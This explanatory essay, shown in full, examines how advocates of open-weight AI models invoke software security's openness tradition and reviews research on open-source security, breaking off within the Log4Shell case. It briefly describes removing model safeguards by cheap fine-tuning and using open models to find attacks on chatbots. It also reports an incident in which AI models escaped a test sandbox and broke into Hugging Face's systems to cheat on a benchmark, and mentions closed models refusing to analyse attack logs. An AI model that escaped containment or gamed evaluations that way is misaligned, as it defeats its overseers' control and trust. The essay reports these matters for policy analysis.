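# Appeals to Software Security's Openness Tradition in the Debate over Open-Weight AI Models

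## What are open weights, and what is software security's openness tradition?

Open weights are the trained parameters of an artificial intelligence (AI) model that anyone can download, run and modify. Developers have released many models this way since 2023, and companies, academics, civil-liberties groups and governments have argued about whether the most capable models should be released too. Advocates of release draw much of their case from the history of computer security. They argue that software became safer because many people could read its code, that vendors fixed flaws because researchers published them, and that the US government's attempt to restrict encryption in the 1990s failed. Critics answer that weights are a different kind of thing from source code, and that no one can patch a model once it is on an attacker's machine.

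### What a downloaded model allows

A language model turns an input, such as a question, into an output through a very long calculation. The weights are the numbers in that calculation, and there are often billions of them. Software sets them during training, adjusting them over a vast number of examples until the model does what its developer wants. Some developers keep the weights to themselves, which makes the model closed. People can use a closed model through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another, but they don't get a copy of the weights.

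Anyone who holds a model's weights can run it on a private computer or a rented server, so a hospital or bank can use it without sending confidential records to the developer. They can also change the model, usually by fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model and can add abilities or weaken safeguards. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the US president on telecommunications policy, lists other methods that need no new data: storing the weights at lower precision, removing some of them, or merging several models into one. All of these methods typically take far less money, skill and computing power than training a model from scratch.

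Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2024), in *Open-Access AI*, give two examples of modified models. One is harmless, a general model that engineers retrain on Stephen Sondheim's lyrics until it writes in that style. The other is "badLlama", a version of Meta's Llama model without the original's safeguards. They estimate that removing such safeguards costs less than $200. According to *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023), a user could remove the safety filter of the image generator Stable Diffusion even more easily, by deleting a single line of the code that runs it.

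Users of closed models also get around safeguards, by clever prompting or by fine-tuning through the API. But the developer of a closed model can look at what customers submit and cut them off. A developer who has released the weights can do neither, and cannot recall the file. Mistral AI, a French company, released Mixtral 8x7b over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol designed, NTIA notes, so that no single party could control it.

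### How open weights differ from open-source software

Programmers write software as source code, text that other programmers can read. Software is open source if anyone may read, change and redistribute its source code under a licence that does not discriminate by user or purpose. The non-profit Open Source Initiative lists and explains ten formal criteria in *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* (2006). Criterion 2 requires the source code to be in "the preferred form in which a programmer would modify the program". Criterion 5 forbids discrimination against persons or groups, and criterion 6 forbids restrictions on what people use the program for.

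Meta has promoted its Llama models as open source, but they fail on all three counts. The *Llama 3.2 Community License* requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for a separate licence, and requires everyone to follow an acceptable-use policy. The *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* keeps both conditions. The Open Source Initiative had already objected to Llama 2's licence in *Meta’s LLaMa license is not Open Source*, which accused Meta of confusing open source with "resources available to some users under some conditions". The Center for Democracy & Technology (2024), a US civil-liberties group, pointed out in a comment to NTIA that some developers restrict use because of safety concerns rather than for commercial reasons.

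For security, the licence terms probably matter least. Seger and colleagues observe that criminals will ignore them. Meta could also fix most of the breaches by rewriting a few paragraphs. The withheld training data is a harder problem. Nobel and colleagues argue that outsiders who have the weights but not the data can tinker with a model but cannot rebuild it, and they compare the attempt to working out a cake's ingredients and baking from the finished cake. They conclude that pull requests and forks, two habits of open-source development, do not carry over. A pull request is a change that an outsider proposes and the project's maintainers merge into the main version. A fork is an independent project that starts from a copy of the code.

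That may be too strict. Thousands of people modify models by working on the weights directly, which makes the weights at least one plausible candidate for the "preferred form". Basdevant, François and colleagues, a group that included people from Meta, Mozilla and the Open Source Initiative itself, found the notion of modifying the source code "fuzzy" when they applied it to a model (*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models*, 2024). They left open whether the data or the model is the real source, and mentioned early projects that try to let outsiders submit patches to a model's weights. A few developers avoid the problem by publishing everything. Seger and colleagues cite GPT-J, whose makers released the code, weights and training data together. Most well-known "open" models come with much less, so "open weights" is the more accurate name for them.

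### Three strands of the tradition

The oldest strand is public review, which starts with military ciphers. In January 1883, Auguste Kerckhoffs's *La cryptographie militaire* set out six requirements for an army's cipher system. The second is that the system must not require secrecy and can fall into enemy hands without trouble. This requirement covers the tables, code books and machines, but the key, which the correspondents can change at will, stays secret. Kerckhoffs reasoned that too many people handle the equipment and that any engagement might compromise it. Cryptographers now call this Kerckhoffs's principle, and they call the opposite practice, relying on a secret design for protection, security through obscurity. The principle requires designers to assume that the enemy has the system, but does not require anyone to disclose it.

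The idea of letting people inspect a design, rather than just assuming attackers have it, came later. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder, two computer scientists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, listed "open design" among their principles for protecting information in a 1975 paper, which Levchenko (2017) reproduces in *Principles* for a university security course. They argued that many reviewers can examine an open mechanism without endangering it, that a sceptical user can check that it is good enough, and that no one can realistically keep a widely distributed system secret anyway. They acknowledged in a footnote that not everyone agreed. People used to military security, they wrote, accepted that a mechanism should not depend on the attacker's ignorance but still saw value in hiding it, since a secret design makes breaking in harder and raises the risk of detection. The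 US standards agency, NIST, later adopted open design as official advice, writing in its 2008 *Guide to General Server Security* that security should not depend on "the secrecy of the implementation or its components".

The best-known version comes from the programmer Eric Raymond's essay *The Cathedral and the Bazaar* (Raymond 1997), which he presented at a Linux conference in May 1997. Linux is an operating system that Linus Torvalds built with volunteers over the internet, releasing new versions early and often. Raymond wanted to explain why it was not full of bugs. In the section *Release Early, Release Often*, he argued that when enough people test a program and help develop it, they will soon pin down nearly any problem, and at least one of them will find the repair obvious. He put this more briefly and less carefully as "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow", and named it Linus's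 law.

The careful form of the law includes conditions that the slogan leaves out. It concerns people who test the program and help write it, not people who merely could read it, and it covers bugs in general rather than security holes. Torvalds also corrected an earlier wording of Raymond's, saying that the person who finds a problem is usually not the one who understands and fixes it, and that finding it is the bigger challenge. The law therefore requires people to do both.

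Disclosure of flaws is a separate strand, concerned with what people should do when they discover one. Its adherents, mostly independent security researchers, hold that vendors tend to put off repairs until someone makes the flaw public, and that silence helps only the attackers who already know about it. Kerckhoffs had made a similar argument. He complained that French professors were recommending ciphers for war that a moderately experienced codebreaker could solve within an hour, and he did not think that exposing this made him a bad citizen, even though foreign enemies might exploit it. Software researchers have mostly disagreed about timing. Some favoured publishing everything immediately, while others settled on coordinated disclosure, in which the finder reports the flaw privately to whoever can fix it and publishes after a fix or an agreed delay. Both approaches assume that somebody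 can make a fix and that users will install it.

The last strand is resistance to government limits on encryption. The disputes, known as the crypto wars, were fiercest in the 1990s, when the United States restricted exports of strong encryption and the encryption program PGP spread around the world regardless. Cryptographers, civil-liberties groups and much of the software industry argued that the mathematics was already public, that limits would burden law-abiding users most, and that publishing code was a form of speech. Some of them also drew on the public-review strand. In *saltzer and schroeder on information protection*, an April 1993 message to the Cypherpunks, a mailing list of programmers who wanted everyone to have strong encryption, peter (1993) appealed to both Kerckhoffs and Saltzer and Schroeder and declared that experts "dismiss" systems that hide their algorithms. The open-source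 movement took a milder position. Under criterion 5, as the Open Source Initiative explains it, a licence may warn users about export restrictions but may not include them among its own terms. The Center for Democracy & Technology has already applied the speech argument to AI, telling NTIA that the First Amendment might constrain any rules on publishing weights.

### Three claims that people run together

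An advocate can draw at least three different claims from this history, and evidence for one of them is not evidence for the others.

**Openness makes the published thing itself more secure.** People make this claim when they apply Linus's law to security, and Saltzer and Schroeder make the same point about reviewers. The university text *Secure Design Principles* presents it as a bonus on top of Kerckhoffs's principle that a design should not rely on secrecy, since public code gives more people the chance to find and report flaws. Applied to a model, the claim would be that outside scrutiny leaves it with fewer defects, such as ways for a stranger to make it ignore its operator's instructions.

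**Openness helps defenders more than attackers.** This claim is about everyone else's security, and it can be false even when openness improves the software itself. Volunteers might fix every bug in a vulnerability scanner, a program that searches other people's systems for weaknesses, and so give attackers a better tool. Seger and colleagues accept that openness in traditional software has aided defence more than misuse, but they expect the opposite for highly capable models. Much of the disagreement over open weights is about whether they are right.

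**Restricting publication does not work.** The argument is that the same thing will leak or appear in another country anyway, so a person can accept it and still think that publication does harm. This is the main lesson that advocates take from the crypto wars. Saltzer and Schroeder's remark about secrecy also supports it, but they were writing about systems already in wide distribution. A model that has never left its developer's servers is in a different position, and NTIA said that restrictions would be most effective on weights not yet widely released.

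These claims often appear together. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), for instance, argues that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and, shortly afterward, that transparency "can be more secure than obscurity."

### Main dates

- **March 2023.** Someone leaked the weights of LLaMA, Meta's first model of that name, about a week after the company had begun offering them to researchers case by case.
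- **October 2023.** Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, published its "Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness".
- **February 2024.** NTIA asked for public comment on models with widely available weights, and it issued its report that July.
- **January 2025.** The Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of R1, a model that works through problems step by step before answering, under a licence that permits almost any use.
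- **July 2026.** Microsoft published the industry letter in favour of open weights, which had more than 270 signatories by early August.

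## How did advocates of open weights use Linus's law?

Advocates of open weights seldom quoted Raymond. Most relied on a looser version of his law, that technology gets safer when more people can inspect it, and treated software's record as proof. Some then argued that a published model would end up with fewer flaws, and others that defenders would benefit from having it.

### The first appeals, 2023

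In June 2023, three months after the LLaMA leak, Irving Wladawsky-Berger compared the argument over AI with one from the late 1990s in *Are Open AI Models Safe?*, written for the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports Linux and many other open-source projects. He had led IBM's adoption of Linux and co-chaired the President's Information Technology Advisory Committee when it considered whether the US government should use open-source software on supercomputers, which were very important to national security. He quoted the committee's answer and complained that people were now "revisiting settled questions about the safety of open source systems".

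In *Developing Open Source Software To Advance High End Computing* (2000), PITAC had been less sure, finding only that open source "may offer potential security advantages". It reasoned that developers who can read the code can check it for hidden back doors, and that more programmers will be looking for bugs and writing fixes. The second reason is a tentative form of Linus's law, and Raymond himself took part in the workshop that informed the report. But only one of the committee's twelve findings was about security. Its main worry was that companies no longer made enough money from supercomputer software to keep writing it. The committee ran no security tests, and it asked the government to study what open development would mean for export controls and national security. Wladawsky-Berger wrote that the intervening decades had tested and validated the answer, but he cited no tests either.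 He also wrote that Meta shared LLaMA's code with vetted researchers, although they had to apply for the weights, not the code.

Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* appeared that October, around the time of the British government's AI Safety Summit. Its signatories conceded that bad actors can abuse open models, but said that the same is true of proprietary technology and that "increasing public access and scrutiny makes technology safer, not more dangerous". They said they had seen this "time and time again", but gave no example. More than 1,500 people signed within about a week, and the total later reached 1,821. The signatories included the security expert Bruce Schneier, Meta's Yann LeCun and the heads of the Open Source Initiative and the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT).

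The statement commits its signatories to less than its tone suggests. It calls for "a spectrum of approaches" to openness and acknowledges that the signatories disagreed about how developers should manage and release open-source AI. Someone could sign it and still want a developer to keep its most dangerous model closed. A week later, two of the organisers, Surman and François, wrote in *A Third Way on AI* that open source was "neither a silver bullet nor a danger". As an example of its benefits, they said it had caught critical bugs in the tools people use to develop AI. Those tools are ordinary software, so we can't learn much about weights from this example.

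Mark Surman, the president of the Mozilla Foundation, gave the US Senate a better example the next day. In his written statement, *AI Insight Forum*, Surman (2023) pointed out that researchers had used open models to develop a way of testing the safety filters of language models, and that this method also exposed a weakness in popular closed chatbots. This is evidence that access to weights helps outsiders find flaws, including flaws in models they can't download.

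### Andreessen on hiding source code

Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), made the most detailed case against security through obscurity. At a conference, the economist Tyler Cowen asked him why open-source AI was important for national security. The firm posted the transcript, *America Needs More Techno-Optimism* (a16z 2024), on 13 March 2024. The conversation was recorded on 30 January, according to the podcast version, Conversations with Tyler's *Marc Andreessen on AI and Dynamism* (2024).

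Andreessen argued that people who want secure systems have to write code that stays secure when everyone can read it, and then publish it, which brings "a lot more eyes on the code" to find whatever problems remain. He said the intuition is that a company should hide its source code so that attackers can't look for flaws, but the flaws are still there, and anyone who gets hold of the code has a "complete index of all the problems". He thought stealing the code was easy, since a thief could get a member of the cleaning staff to put a USB stick into a machine at three in the morning.

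The first half of this is Kerckhoffs's principle and the second half is Linus's law. Andreessen never connected either of them to weights, even though he had told Cowen earlier in the conversation that a language model was a giant matrix of numbers. The connection matters because stolen source code shows a thief the weak points of a system that a company runs, while stolen weights give the thief the model itself, with everything it can do. Easy theft is a good reason to doubt that a developer can keep its weights secret for long, but publishing them would give everyone what the thief wanted.

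In answer to a different question, Andreessen accepted that AI would make cyberattacks easier to create and launch, but said that each such threat has a corresponding defence that somebody has to build. He acknowledged that a cynic would call this an arms race. He was arguing for building AI defences, and his argument would hold just as well if the models behind them were closed.

### CDT's argument by analogy

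CDT's comment to NTIA of 27 March 2024 is more careful than any of these. CDT concluded that open models would probably bring substantial benefits, and explicitly described this conclusion as "based on analogy" to open-source software as well as on developments since the launch of ChatGPT. Much of the analogy is economic. For example, CDT reported that 96% of code bases include open-source software, and that by one Harvard Business School estimate companies would have to spend 3.5 times as much on software without it. CDT added that the history of open source does not guarantee similar results for AI.

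CDT quoted Linus's law as an "old saying". It compared publishing code to recruiting an army of white-hat hackers, who look for flaws so they can be fixed, to counter the black-hat hackers who will attack the software anyway. It also argued that secrecy works badly for software in particular because attackers can probe anything connected to the internet as often as they like.

CDT's supporting evidence bears on different parts of this argument:

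- **OSS-Fuzz** is a Google project that continuously tests hundreds of open-source programs by feeding them unexpected inputs and watching for failures. It finds real bugs, but it does so by automation. That suggests published code is easy to test, and leaves open how many volunteers read it.
- **NIST's advice on open design** supports only Kerckhoffs's principle, which a company can follow without publishing anything.
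- **The Defense Department's guidance** is the closest to Linus's law. It holds that "broad peer review" of public source code improves reliability and security, because reviewers catch defects that the core team might miss. However, this comes from a page of frequently asked questions rather than from a measurement.

CDT then listed several ways in which weights differ from code, conceded that the old assumptions may not all hold, and called for more study. For the rest of its argument, it relied on research about AI itself. Researchers had found images of child sexual abuse in LAION, a data set that developers use to train both open and closed models, because the data set was open to public inspection. Others had used open models to show that fine-tuning weakens safeguards even when the person doing it means no harm. A third group had used Vicuna, a chatbot built from Llama, to find attacks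 to try on OpenAI's GPT-4.

CDT also described what researchers lose when they can't see inside a model. One team found that GPT-4 was more likely to suggest a death sentence for defendants whose statements were in African American English. But the team couldn't run all of its tests on GPT-4, partly because OpenAI's API gave probabilities for only the five most likely next words or word fragments. An auditor with the weights can calculate how a small change to the input would affect the output, and can use this to search for inputs that defeat the safeguards with much less trial and error.

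This is a good case that outsiders learn more from open models. But the LAION example is about open data, and most open-weight developers don't publish their data. The other examples show people finding problems, but none shows an outsider's repair reaching everyone who runs the model. A developer could also give selected auditors the weights privately. CDT would presumably answer with its complaint that developers of closed models control who may test them and how. It cited an open letter in which more than 300 researchers objected that AI companies had suspended researchers' accounts.

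### Zuckerberg's two kinds of harm

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, published "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward" in July 2024, alongside a new version of Llama. He began with Linux, which had overtaken closed versions of the Unix operating system, and predicted that AI would develop similarly. He then divided the dangers of AI into unintentional harm and intentional harm by bad actors.

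In his essay, Zuckerberg used Linus's law only when discussing unintentional harm, which he said covers most of people's concerns about AI. He wrote that for this kind of harm, open source "should be significantly safer since the systems are more transparent", as quoted in Platformer's *Meta unleashes its Llama*. He added that open-source software had historically been more secure because people could scrutinise it widely.

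Zuckerberg needed another argument about intentional harm, because criminals have no wish to find and fix a model's flaws. He argued that if everyone has access to similar models, governments and large institutions can use their greater computing power to keep smaller bad actors in check. He said that Meta already did this on its social networks. The comparison makes his case look somewhat stronger than it is, because Meta owns those networks and can delete an attacker's account, while a hospital under attack cannot. A year later, Nolan (2025) reported in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful'* that Zuckerberg now expected Meta to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" because of the risks of superintelligence.

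### The argument, premise by premise

The appeal to Linus's law has six steps:

1. Publishing a program's source code lets many people examine it.
2. Enough capable people do examine it, and they find flaws that its developers missed.
3. Someone repairs those flaws, and users install the repairs.
4. Published software therefore tends to become more secure than secret software.
5. Weights resemble source code in the respects that matter for steps 1 to 3.
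6. Published models therefore tend to become safer than closed ones.

The argument about defenders is shorter, and it doesn't depend on any of these steps:

7. Attackers will have capable AI whether or not developers publish their weights.
8. Defenders can protect themselves better with models that they can inspect, adapt and run on their own computers.
9. Publishing weights helps defenders more than it helps attackers.
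10. Publishing weights therefore makes everyone more secure.

Most of the documents treat step 4 as historical fact and go straight to step 6. Wladawsky-Berger and Andreessen never mention step 5, and only CDT examines it at length. The documents also give little attention to step 3, although Raymond's careful wording of the law depends on it. In the second argument, people tend to leave out step 9. It is easy to show that defenders would benefit from a model, but step 10 follows only if attackers would benefit less.

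### The industry letter of July 2026

Both arguments returned in July 2026 with far more corporate support. Moonshot, a Chinese company, had announced an open-weight model, Kimi K3, and said that it rivalled the best from OpenAI and Anthropic. Shepard (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi*, reported that the announcement rattled investors and led policymakers in Washington to talk of cracking down on Chinese AI. On 24 July, a week after the announcement, 25 companies and other organisations published "Open Weights and American AI Leadership". The number of signatories grew to 77 by 28 July (PPC Land, 2026), 235 by 2 August (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*) and more than 270 by 3 August, according to Microsoft.

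Most of the letter is about economics, and two paragraphs cover security. In the first, the signatories argue that attackers use advanced AI and that defenders need models of comparable ability to detect, simulate and respond to threats. In the second, they write that a broad community can examine how open models behave, identify vulnerabilities, develop safeguards and improve the models over time. They say open-source software showed that transparency "can be more secure than obscurity", and that AI safety "may depend" on letting more people test and strengthen models. They also admit that released weights are beyond the developer's control and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse, but they don't discuss the problem this creates for step 3.

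Three days later, the Linux Foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026) made the claim without the hedge: "Transparency has repeatedly proven more secure than obscurity." It also usefully distinguished between the two parts of an AI agent, a system that takes actions for its user. One part is the model, and the other is the harness, the program that feeds the model information and carries out its decisions. A harness is ordinary software that people can read and patch, so Linus's law applies to it without any analogy. But a developer can publish a harness and keep the model closed, so this is a better argument for open-source tools than for open weights.

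Nvidia, which makes most of its money from AI chips, launched the Open Secure AI Alliance on the same day and focused on defenders. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) describes the incident that supporters cited most. During a test, OpenAI's models escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, to try to cheat on a benchmark. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack logs, closed models refused on security grounds, so it used open models that it could run itself. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic won't defend open weights*, a Chinese open-weight model, GLM-5.2, reviewed more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions.

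This is strong evidence for step 8, at least in one emergency. It doesn't show whether defenders gain more than attackers overall, and it doesn't bear on Linus's law, because nobody was looking for flaws in GLM-5.2. Closed developers could also reduce such refusals by approving defenders in advance. Anthropic gives vetted organisations early access to its models for cybersecurity through Project Glasswing.

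The documents compare as follows:

| Document | Does the model itself become safer? | Do defenders gain? |
|---|---|---|
| Wladawsky-Berger, June 2023 | Yes, by extension from source code | Not discussed |
| Mozilla, October 2023 | Yes, as a claim about technology in general | Not discussed |
| a16z (Andreessen), March 2024 | Yes, by extension from source code | Yes, but from AI in general |
| CDT, March 2024 | Perhaps, with doubts about the analogy | Researchers and auditors do |
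| Zuckerberg, July 2024 | Yes, for unintentional harm | Yes, if they have more computing power |
| Microsoft and other signatories, July 2026 | Yes, in hedged terms | Yes |
| Nvidia's alliance, July 2026 | Not the main point | Yes |

### Amodei's reply

Anthropic, which sells access to its closed Claude models, did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded on 27 July in a post on the company's website. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open weights and called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He also argued that a ban on American companies using Chinese models would not reach bad actors, who are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses.

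Amodei accepted most of the letter's economic case. He agreed that open weights expand access to AI, strengthen competition for at least some uses and give customers more control. He also agreed that governments should use targeted measures to deal with abuses of distillation, the practice of training one model on another's outputs.

He disputed two claims, corresponding to the two arguments above. The first was that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, and the second was that broad access to AI capabilities necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite was "at least as likely" in both cases. Elsewhere in the post he gave the familiar reasons, that developers cannot easily guard, monitor or withdraw open models. Against the claim about defenders, he gave the example that a sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus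 into a pandemic weapon using widely available materials, while developing and distributing a defence would take years even in the best case.

Amodei introduced the word "necessarily". The signatories wrote "can" and "may" and never said outright that defenders would gain more than attackers, so he was arguing against a stronger claim than the letter made. Still, they were asking policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions", and the security paragraphs support that request only if something like step 9 is true for the most capable models. His biology example is a fair challenge to step 9, because most of the letter's discussion of defence is about cybersecurity. He did not challenge what the letter said about the history of open-source software.

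Amodei wanted developers to test all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, before release and to let the results show whether open ones are riskier. He mentioned research, some of it Anthropic's, that might make open weights safer. Testing would settle part of the dispute by showing what a model can do, but it is less likely to show whether attackers or defenders will use it more.

The Next Web found Anthropic's position awkward for another reason. In June the US government had ordered the company to bar foreign nationals from its two most powerful models, and it had to switch them off for everyone. Anthropic objected that other models offered the same capability, and about 100 security leaders protested that the order took the best models away from defenders. Supporters of open weights make similar arguments. But as The Next Web acknowledged, Anthropic was asking to keep selling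 access to models it controlled. That is consistent with opposing the release of weights that nobody can recall.

### Commercial interests

People on both sides had money at stake. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* (2026) noted that none of the first 25 signatories sold access to a closed frontier model, and that the model developers among them already published weights. Nvidia sells more chips when more organisations run their own models. Earlier advocates also had financial interests. Zuckerberg wrote in 2024 that selling access to models was not Meta's business, and Andreessen was a longtime member of Meta's board. Surman had warned the Senate that some companies used "narratives of openness as a facade".

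Anthropic had at least as much to lose from cheap open models. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reported that the company was valued at $965 billion in May and was preparing to sell shares to the public. The White House had also accused Moonshot of distilling one of Anthropic's models to build Kimi K3. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had advised the Trump administration on AI, accused Anthropic of trying to "kneecap open source", and the investor Bill Gurley attributed its reluctance to corporate strategy. Amodei acknowledged that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, but said this had never been his goal.

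Google's and OpenAI's signatures are harder to explain by revenue, since both companies sell mostly closed models. Their names were not on the letter on 24 July, but they signed over the following weekend. Signing required little of them, however, because the letter did not commit anyone to releasing a model.

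## How well did openness protect software, and what did each side leave out?

Most advocates of open weights took it as settled that published software ends up more secure than secret software. Researchers have been testing that belief since the early 2000s and have found little support for it or for the opposite belief. Publishing code helps both the people who want to fix it and those who want to attack it. Which group gains more seems to depend on who looks at the code and how quickly repairs reach users.

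### Why openness might make no difference

The Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson argued in a 2002 paper, *Security in Open versus Closed Systems*, that openness helps attackers and defenders equally in ideal conditions. He set out the assumptions more fully in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent*.

His argument starts from the fact that testers find the most obvious bugs first. A bug that causes a failure every ten minutes or so tends to turn up within ten minutes of testing, while one that causes a failure every 10,000 hours takes about 10,000 hours to find. If a bug causes failures at rate E, the chance that it remains undetected after t random tests is e^(−Et). The combined failure rate of the bugs likely to remain in a large program is about K/t, where K depends on the code's initial quality. So doubling the testing halves the failure rate. For security, a failure means that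 an attacker's test finds a vulnerability.

Suppose that hiding the source code makes every bug λ times harder to find. Attackers will then succeed λ times less often, at a rate of K/(λt). But if defenders also had to test without the source, their t hours of testing were only as effective as t/λ hours with it, which makes the failure rate λ times higher. The two effects cancel, and the failure rate is K/t again.

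Anderson's later paper uses λ = 5, but a factor of 10 makes the arithmetic easier. Suppose that defenders test a program for 10,000 hours, and that K is 1, so that when everyone has the source an attacker needs about 10,000 hours to find a hole. The other cases follow:

| Who can read the source code? | Attacker's expected time to find a hole |
|---|---|
| Defenders and attackers | 10,000 hours |
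| Neither | 10,000 hours |
| Defenders only | 100,000 hours |
| Attackers only | 1,000 hours |

A company that keeps its code secret hopes to be in the third row, since its own staff can read the source. Anderson expected this advantage to fade, because outside testers of a popular product, who lack the source, soon do far more testing than the staff did. The last row shows what happens if someone then steals the code. It gives some support to Andreessen's warning about theft, because a company that relied mainly on outside testing could end up worse off than if it had published the code from the start.

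Some people thought Anderson was saying that open source has no advantages. He replied that the result holds only in an ideal world, and that it is useful for showing which departures from that world matter. The proof assumes that a program has many independent bugs, that people find them at random, and that someone fixes each one immediately.

The last assumption is probably the least realistic. Anderson cited a study showing that IBM fixed bugs in its mainframes the eighth time customers reported them. Customers also have good reasons to delay an update, since it might stop a critical system from working. Anderson thought most network attacks at the time used flaws that already had a patch. When repairs are this slow, finding flaws faster can help attackers more than defenders.

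People choose where to look for bugs. Attackers can use source code to find the newest parts of a program, which have the most bugs. Volunteers mostly fix what annoys them, and Anderson doubted that they would ever study Linux's smartcard drivers as closely as a hostile government might.

Other departures favour openness. Programmers may take more care if they know strangers will read their work, which lowers K, and users of open software may report problems more usefully, which makes each hour of testing more effective. Anderson noted that Windows and Linux each had about fifty reported vulnerabilities a year, although Windows had perhaps 10 to 20 times as many users to test it. He inferred that better code or better testing made up for Linux's smaller number of users. This inference is loose because more people were also trying to break Windows.

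Very rare bugs give attackers an advantage whether or not the code is public. Anderson imagined a program with a million bugs, each of which takes a billion hours to find. An attacker needs only one bug, and finding any one of the million takes about 1,000 hours. A defender who works for a million hours will find about 1,000 bugs, and has only a 0.1% chance of having removed the attacker's bug.

### What researchers measured

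If reviewers are reducing the number of flaws left in a program, new ones should become harder to find. Eric Rescorla tested this in *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004), using a US government index of vulnerabilities. He compared two closed systems, Windows NT 4.0 and Solaris 2.5.1, with two open ones, FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0, and counted the flaws found in each quarter after release. None of the four showed a clear decline. When he pooled all his data in the way most favourable to reviewers, flaws had a half-life of about two and a half years, but the data were also consistent with no decline at all.

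Rescorla then asked whether it is worth reporting a flaw. Publishing a fix also tells attackers where the flaw is, and they can use it against anyone who has not updated. Call that damage C_pub. If the finder keeps quiet, there is no damage unless an attacker discovers the same flaw, with probability p. In that case secret attacks do some extra damage, C_priv, before the flaw becomes public anyway. Reporting reduces the expected damage only if:

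p × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub

If secret attacks would do a quarter as much damage as public ones, for example, p has to be above 80%. Rescorla thought p was usually small, because two people are unlikely to find the same flaw in a program that has many. He concluded that the evidence did not show that finding and disclosing flaws was worth the effort. But he cautioned that the data were in "quite bad shape", and noted that faster patching would reduce C_pub and strengthen the case for disclosure.

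In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Ozment and Schechter replied with better data on a single open-source operating system, OpenBSD, whose developers have long prioritized security. They examined the source code by hand to determine when 140 vulnerabilities were introduced and fixed, over 7.5 years and 15 releases. Of these, 87 (62%) were already present in the first release they studied. This is to be expected, since at least 61% of the code in the last release had not changed since the first.

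Reports of these old flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second. Ozment and Schechter estimate that people had found about two-thirds of them by the end. This is good evidence that review and repair can improve a program, and it contradicts Rescorla's result. But people took at least 2.6 years to report half of the old flaws. The true figure is higher, because some flaws remained undiscovered and the study measured time only from the 1998 release. The bugs were not shallow, even in a system that its own developers had audited extensively. Ozment and Schechter also had no measure of how hard people were looking, so some of the decline could reflect fading interest.

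Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, later extended the OpenBSD data to 2020 and added nine years of data on the Firefox browser. Both programs had become more secure with age, although newer developers were not necessarily writing safer code. Flaws lasted less time on average in Firefox than in OpenBSD, which Shi and colleagues thought might be due to Firefox's much larger developer community and its bug-tracking system. That fits Linus's law, but Firefox also had almost ten times as many vulnerabilities for its size.

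None of this shows whether open software is safer than closed software. Schryen (2011), in *Is Open Source Security a Myth?*, compared them directly, using 17 widely used packages of similar kinds, such as Firefox with Internet Explorer and the Apache web server with Microsoft's. Eight were open and nine closed. The open packages looked somewhat better:

- **Severity.** The typical open package had a median severity score of 5.7 out of 10, against 6.8 for closed ones. The difference was not statistically significant.
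- **Missing patches.** In the median open package, 17.6% of published vulnerabilities had no patch, compared with 30.4% in the median closed one.
- **Variation.** Closed packages differed much more from one another. Microsoft had left 66% of the published flaws in Internet Explorer 7 unpatched, but only 4% of those in Office 2003.

Schryen concluded that a vendor's own policy matters more to patching than whether it publishes its code, although openness seemed to prevent extremely bad patching. He studied only 17 packages, so he could easily have missed a moderate difference between open and closed software. The figures also leave out flaws that companies found and fixed without disclosing them, which is easier to do with closed code. The study gives little reason to think closed software is safer, but it isn't strong evidence that open software is safer either.

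### Heartbleed, Log4Shell and xz

Three well-known failures show more clearly where openness stops working.

Heartbleed was a flaw in OpenSSL, an open-source library that encrypts traffic for a large share of websites. A version released in March 2012 let one computer check that another was still connected by sending it a short message and asking for it back. The sender also stated the message's length, but OpenSSL did not check it. An attacker could send a tiny message, claim it was 64 kilobytes long, and receive whatever came next in the server's memory, which might include passwords or encryption keys.

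Anyone could have read the faulty lines during the next two years. One of OpenSSL's few core developers had reviewed and accepted them. Some of the world's richest companies relied on OpenSSL, but the project had one full-time developer and received about $2,000 a year in donations, plus some income from contract work. Researchers at Google and at Codenomicon, a Finnish security company, found the flaw independently, and it became public in April 2014. Later that month, the Linux Foundation announced that large technology companies would help pay for OpenSSL and similar projects. Linus's law holds only if enough capable people look at the code, and until then hardly anyone had paid them to do so.

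**Log4Shell** was a flaw in Log4j, a free library that Java programs use to keep records of what they do. Log4j treated certain text in a record as an instruction to fetch something from another computer. An attacker only had to get a program to record such text, for instance by typing it into a log-in form, and the program could download and run the attacker's code.

An engineer at Alibaba privately reported the flaw in Log4j in November 2021, and the library's volunteer maintainers released a fix in about two weeks. The fix was incomplete, so they soon released others. But these releases did not protect the many programs that already contained an old version. Some organisations did not know they were running Log4j, because it was buried inside other libraries or closed commercial products, and they had to wait for their suppliers to update it. In July 2022 the US government's Cyber Safety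 Review Board predicted that vulnerable copies would remain in use for a decade or longer.

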